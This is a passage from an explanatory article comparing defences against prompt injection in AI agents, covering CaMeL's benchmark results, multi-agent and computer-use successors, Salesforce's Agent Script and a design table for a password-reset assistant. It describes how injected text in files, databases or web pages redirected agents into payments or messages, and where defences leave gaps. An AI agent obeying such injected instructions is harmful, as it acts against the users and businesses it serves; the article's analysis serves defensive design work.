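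| System | Model | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks in completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 67% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 71% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 38% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 38% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 65% | 0 of 432 |

In CaMeL, separating the models stopped nearly all the attacks even without policies. Adding the policies stopped the rest but cut the number of completed tasks almost in half. The test used only 16 different tasks, so these percentages are imprecise, and Garby and colleagues were testing a rival to their own system. They cite a separate experiment with a similar result, in which CaMeL completed 7 of 21 messaging tasks with its policies on.

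The scores are low partly because of what users in the benchmark ask for. One user asks the agent to read a bill from a file and pay it, which is impossible under a policy against paying recipients named in untrusted files. A real product could ask the user to approve the payment. That would make some of the blocked tasks possible, but it would bring back the problem of users clicking "approve" out of habit.

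The security results are weaker than they look. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool that the agent's plan would never use, so fixing the plan in advance was generally enough to stop the attack. In both successful attacks on Randori, the user asked the agent to make a payment by following instructions in a file whose contents an attacker had replaced. Tracking where instructions came from can't establish whether they are legitimate when the user has told the agent to follow them.

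Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL's tracking did not fully account for what an observer can infer from a step the program skipped, or from repeated refusals across several attempts. Their own system has a computer-checked proof that rules out such flaws, provided its tools label data correctly and its plans don't mark too much of it as safe.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with its policies turned off, using five models and 112 industrial tasks. CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Having to plan before seeing any data seems to hinder better models less.

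Stronger models may also need the protection less, at least against known attacks. In the same study's security test, attacks on agents without CaMeL succeeded 36.1% of the time with GPT-4.1 and 24.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and never with GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's perfect score may reflect the benchmark's fixed attacks, since people who adapt their attacks have broken every leading model tested in a large competition. A new attack could still succeed against a model with a good record, but it can't make the agent take an action that isn't in the plan.

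CaMeL also costs more to run. According to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task. Someone also has to write and update its policies. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, is nervous about any design that requires users to think about security policies.

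### Successors in 2026

CaMeL was designed for a single agent, and its protection can fail when several work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database, another coordinated the work and a third sent messages. Although each agent ran CaMeL, text from the database still changed what the third agent did. The coordinator had included that text in its instructions to the third agent, which treated them as trusted, and the system did not check the origin of data passed between agents.

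The same thing could happen if the shop's general chatbot handed users to a recovery agent. A sentence typed by a stranger would reach the recovery agent as an instruction from another agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues propose an extension, multi-CaMeL, that sends instructions and data separately and blocks any instruction that contains data from a tool. The average attack success rate fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the extension. On the industrial tasks, the extension lowered the completion rate by a further 3.2 points.

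*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) moves some checks to the planning stage. Suppose a SOC requires approval from its incident response team before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when the agent tried to do so, perhaps after a long analysis. CaMeLoT checks every path through the plan before any tool runs and has the model repair a plan that breaks a rule. It may reject some safe plans because it considers paths that would never occur in practice. Like CaMeL, it trusts the user's prompt, so it can't detect an impostor.

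Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking are harder to protect, because they normally decide each step from what they see. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the privileged model writes a plan with branches for many situations before it sees the screen. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker can't add a step to the plan, but false content on a page can still send the agent down the wrong branch. Foerster and colleagues tried checks against this, but the checks don't guarantee protection.

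*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes a system that hides everything on the screen except content its rules list as trusted. If someone forgets a rule, the agent sees too little instead of too much, which is safer but will frustrate users whenever the agent can't find a button.

### Salesforce's return to fixed steps

Businesses are also moving decisions out of the model for reasons other than security. Salesforce sells Agentforce, a product for building customer service and other business agents. In its technical documentation, Salesforce explains that the language model previously made every decision in real time, "with no guaranteed path through the workflow". Small differences in context could make an agent handle the same input differently. Salesforce considers this acceptable for many conversations but not for loan approvals or patient triage.

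In October 2025, Salesforce launched a new version of its agent software with a programming language called Agent Script, which Tech Brew's *How Salesforce is trying to get companies to trust agents* (2025) describes as a way to make agents more predictable. A company can use it to set some steps in advance and leave others to the model. In *A Practical Guide to Reliable AI Agents That Work*, Salesforce admits that its first agents did not always behave as intended, even with detailed instructions.

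Holmes and McLaughlin report in *Salesforce Executives Say Trust in Large Language Models Has Declined* that some Salesforce executives were telling customers Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on language models. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* quotes Sanjna Parulekar, a senior marketing executive, as saying, "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago." She attributed the decline to the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore instructions.

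Salesforce Ben, a news site about the company's products, interprets the change as more deliberate use of language models, not a retreat from them. That interpretation fits the product better, since Agent Script still leaves the conversation and some of the reasoning to the model. The site quotes a Salesforce executive who said that 90% consistency is "not okay" in finance or healthcare. If five independent steps each went right 90% of the time, the whole process would go right 59% of the time.

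Salesforce has a product to sell, and its statements don't measure how much fixed steps improve results. Its admissions are still informative, because a company that promotes AI agents has little to gain from exaggerating their faults. But a fixed sequence only makes the agent perform each step. If the script for a password reset asks for a name and date of birth, the agent will still send the link to an impostor who knows both.

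### Comparing the designs

| Design | Protection | Lost usefulness | Remaining dependence on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools with the user's permissions | The model can't reach other customers' data or accounts | Little for logged-in customers | Programmers must take the user's identity from the login in every tool |
| Checks in code | A request that breaks a rule fails, whatever the wording | Some honest requests fail; SecureClaw completed 61% of tasks, compared with 70% undefended | Someone must write correct rules and cover every route to the action |
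| Contact on file | An impostor needs control of the owner's phone or mailbox | Owners who have lost their contacts can't get in | Owners must keep contacts current and codes private |
| Human approval | A reviewer can stop unusual requests that satisfy the rules | Delay and staff time | The reviewer must have independent evidence and pay attention |
| Separate reading and planning (CaMeL) | Text in emails or files can't add actions to the plan | 38% of banking tasks completed with policies on, 67% to 71% with them off; almost three times the tokens | Someone must write policies, and users must approve exceptions |

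The percentages come from different models and tasks, so they don't show that SecureClaw is more useful than CaMeL.

For password resets, the shop can combine the first three designs cheaply and keep human approval for account owners who have lost access to their contact details on file. CaMeL would add little, because the assistant has no reason to read emails or web pages. CaMeL better suits an assistant that processes invoices from strangers, if the company can accept more refusals or more requests for approval.
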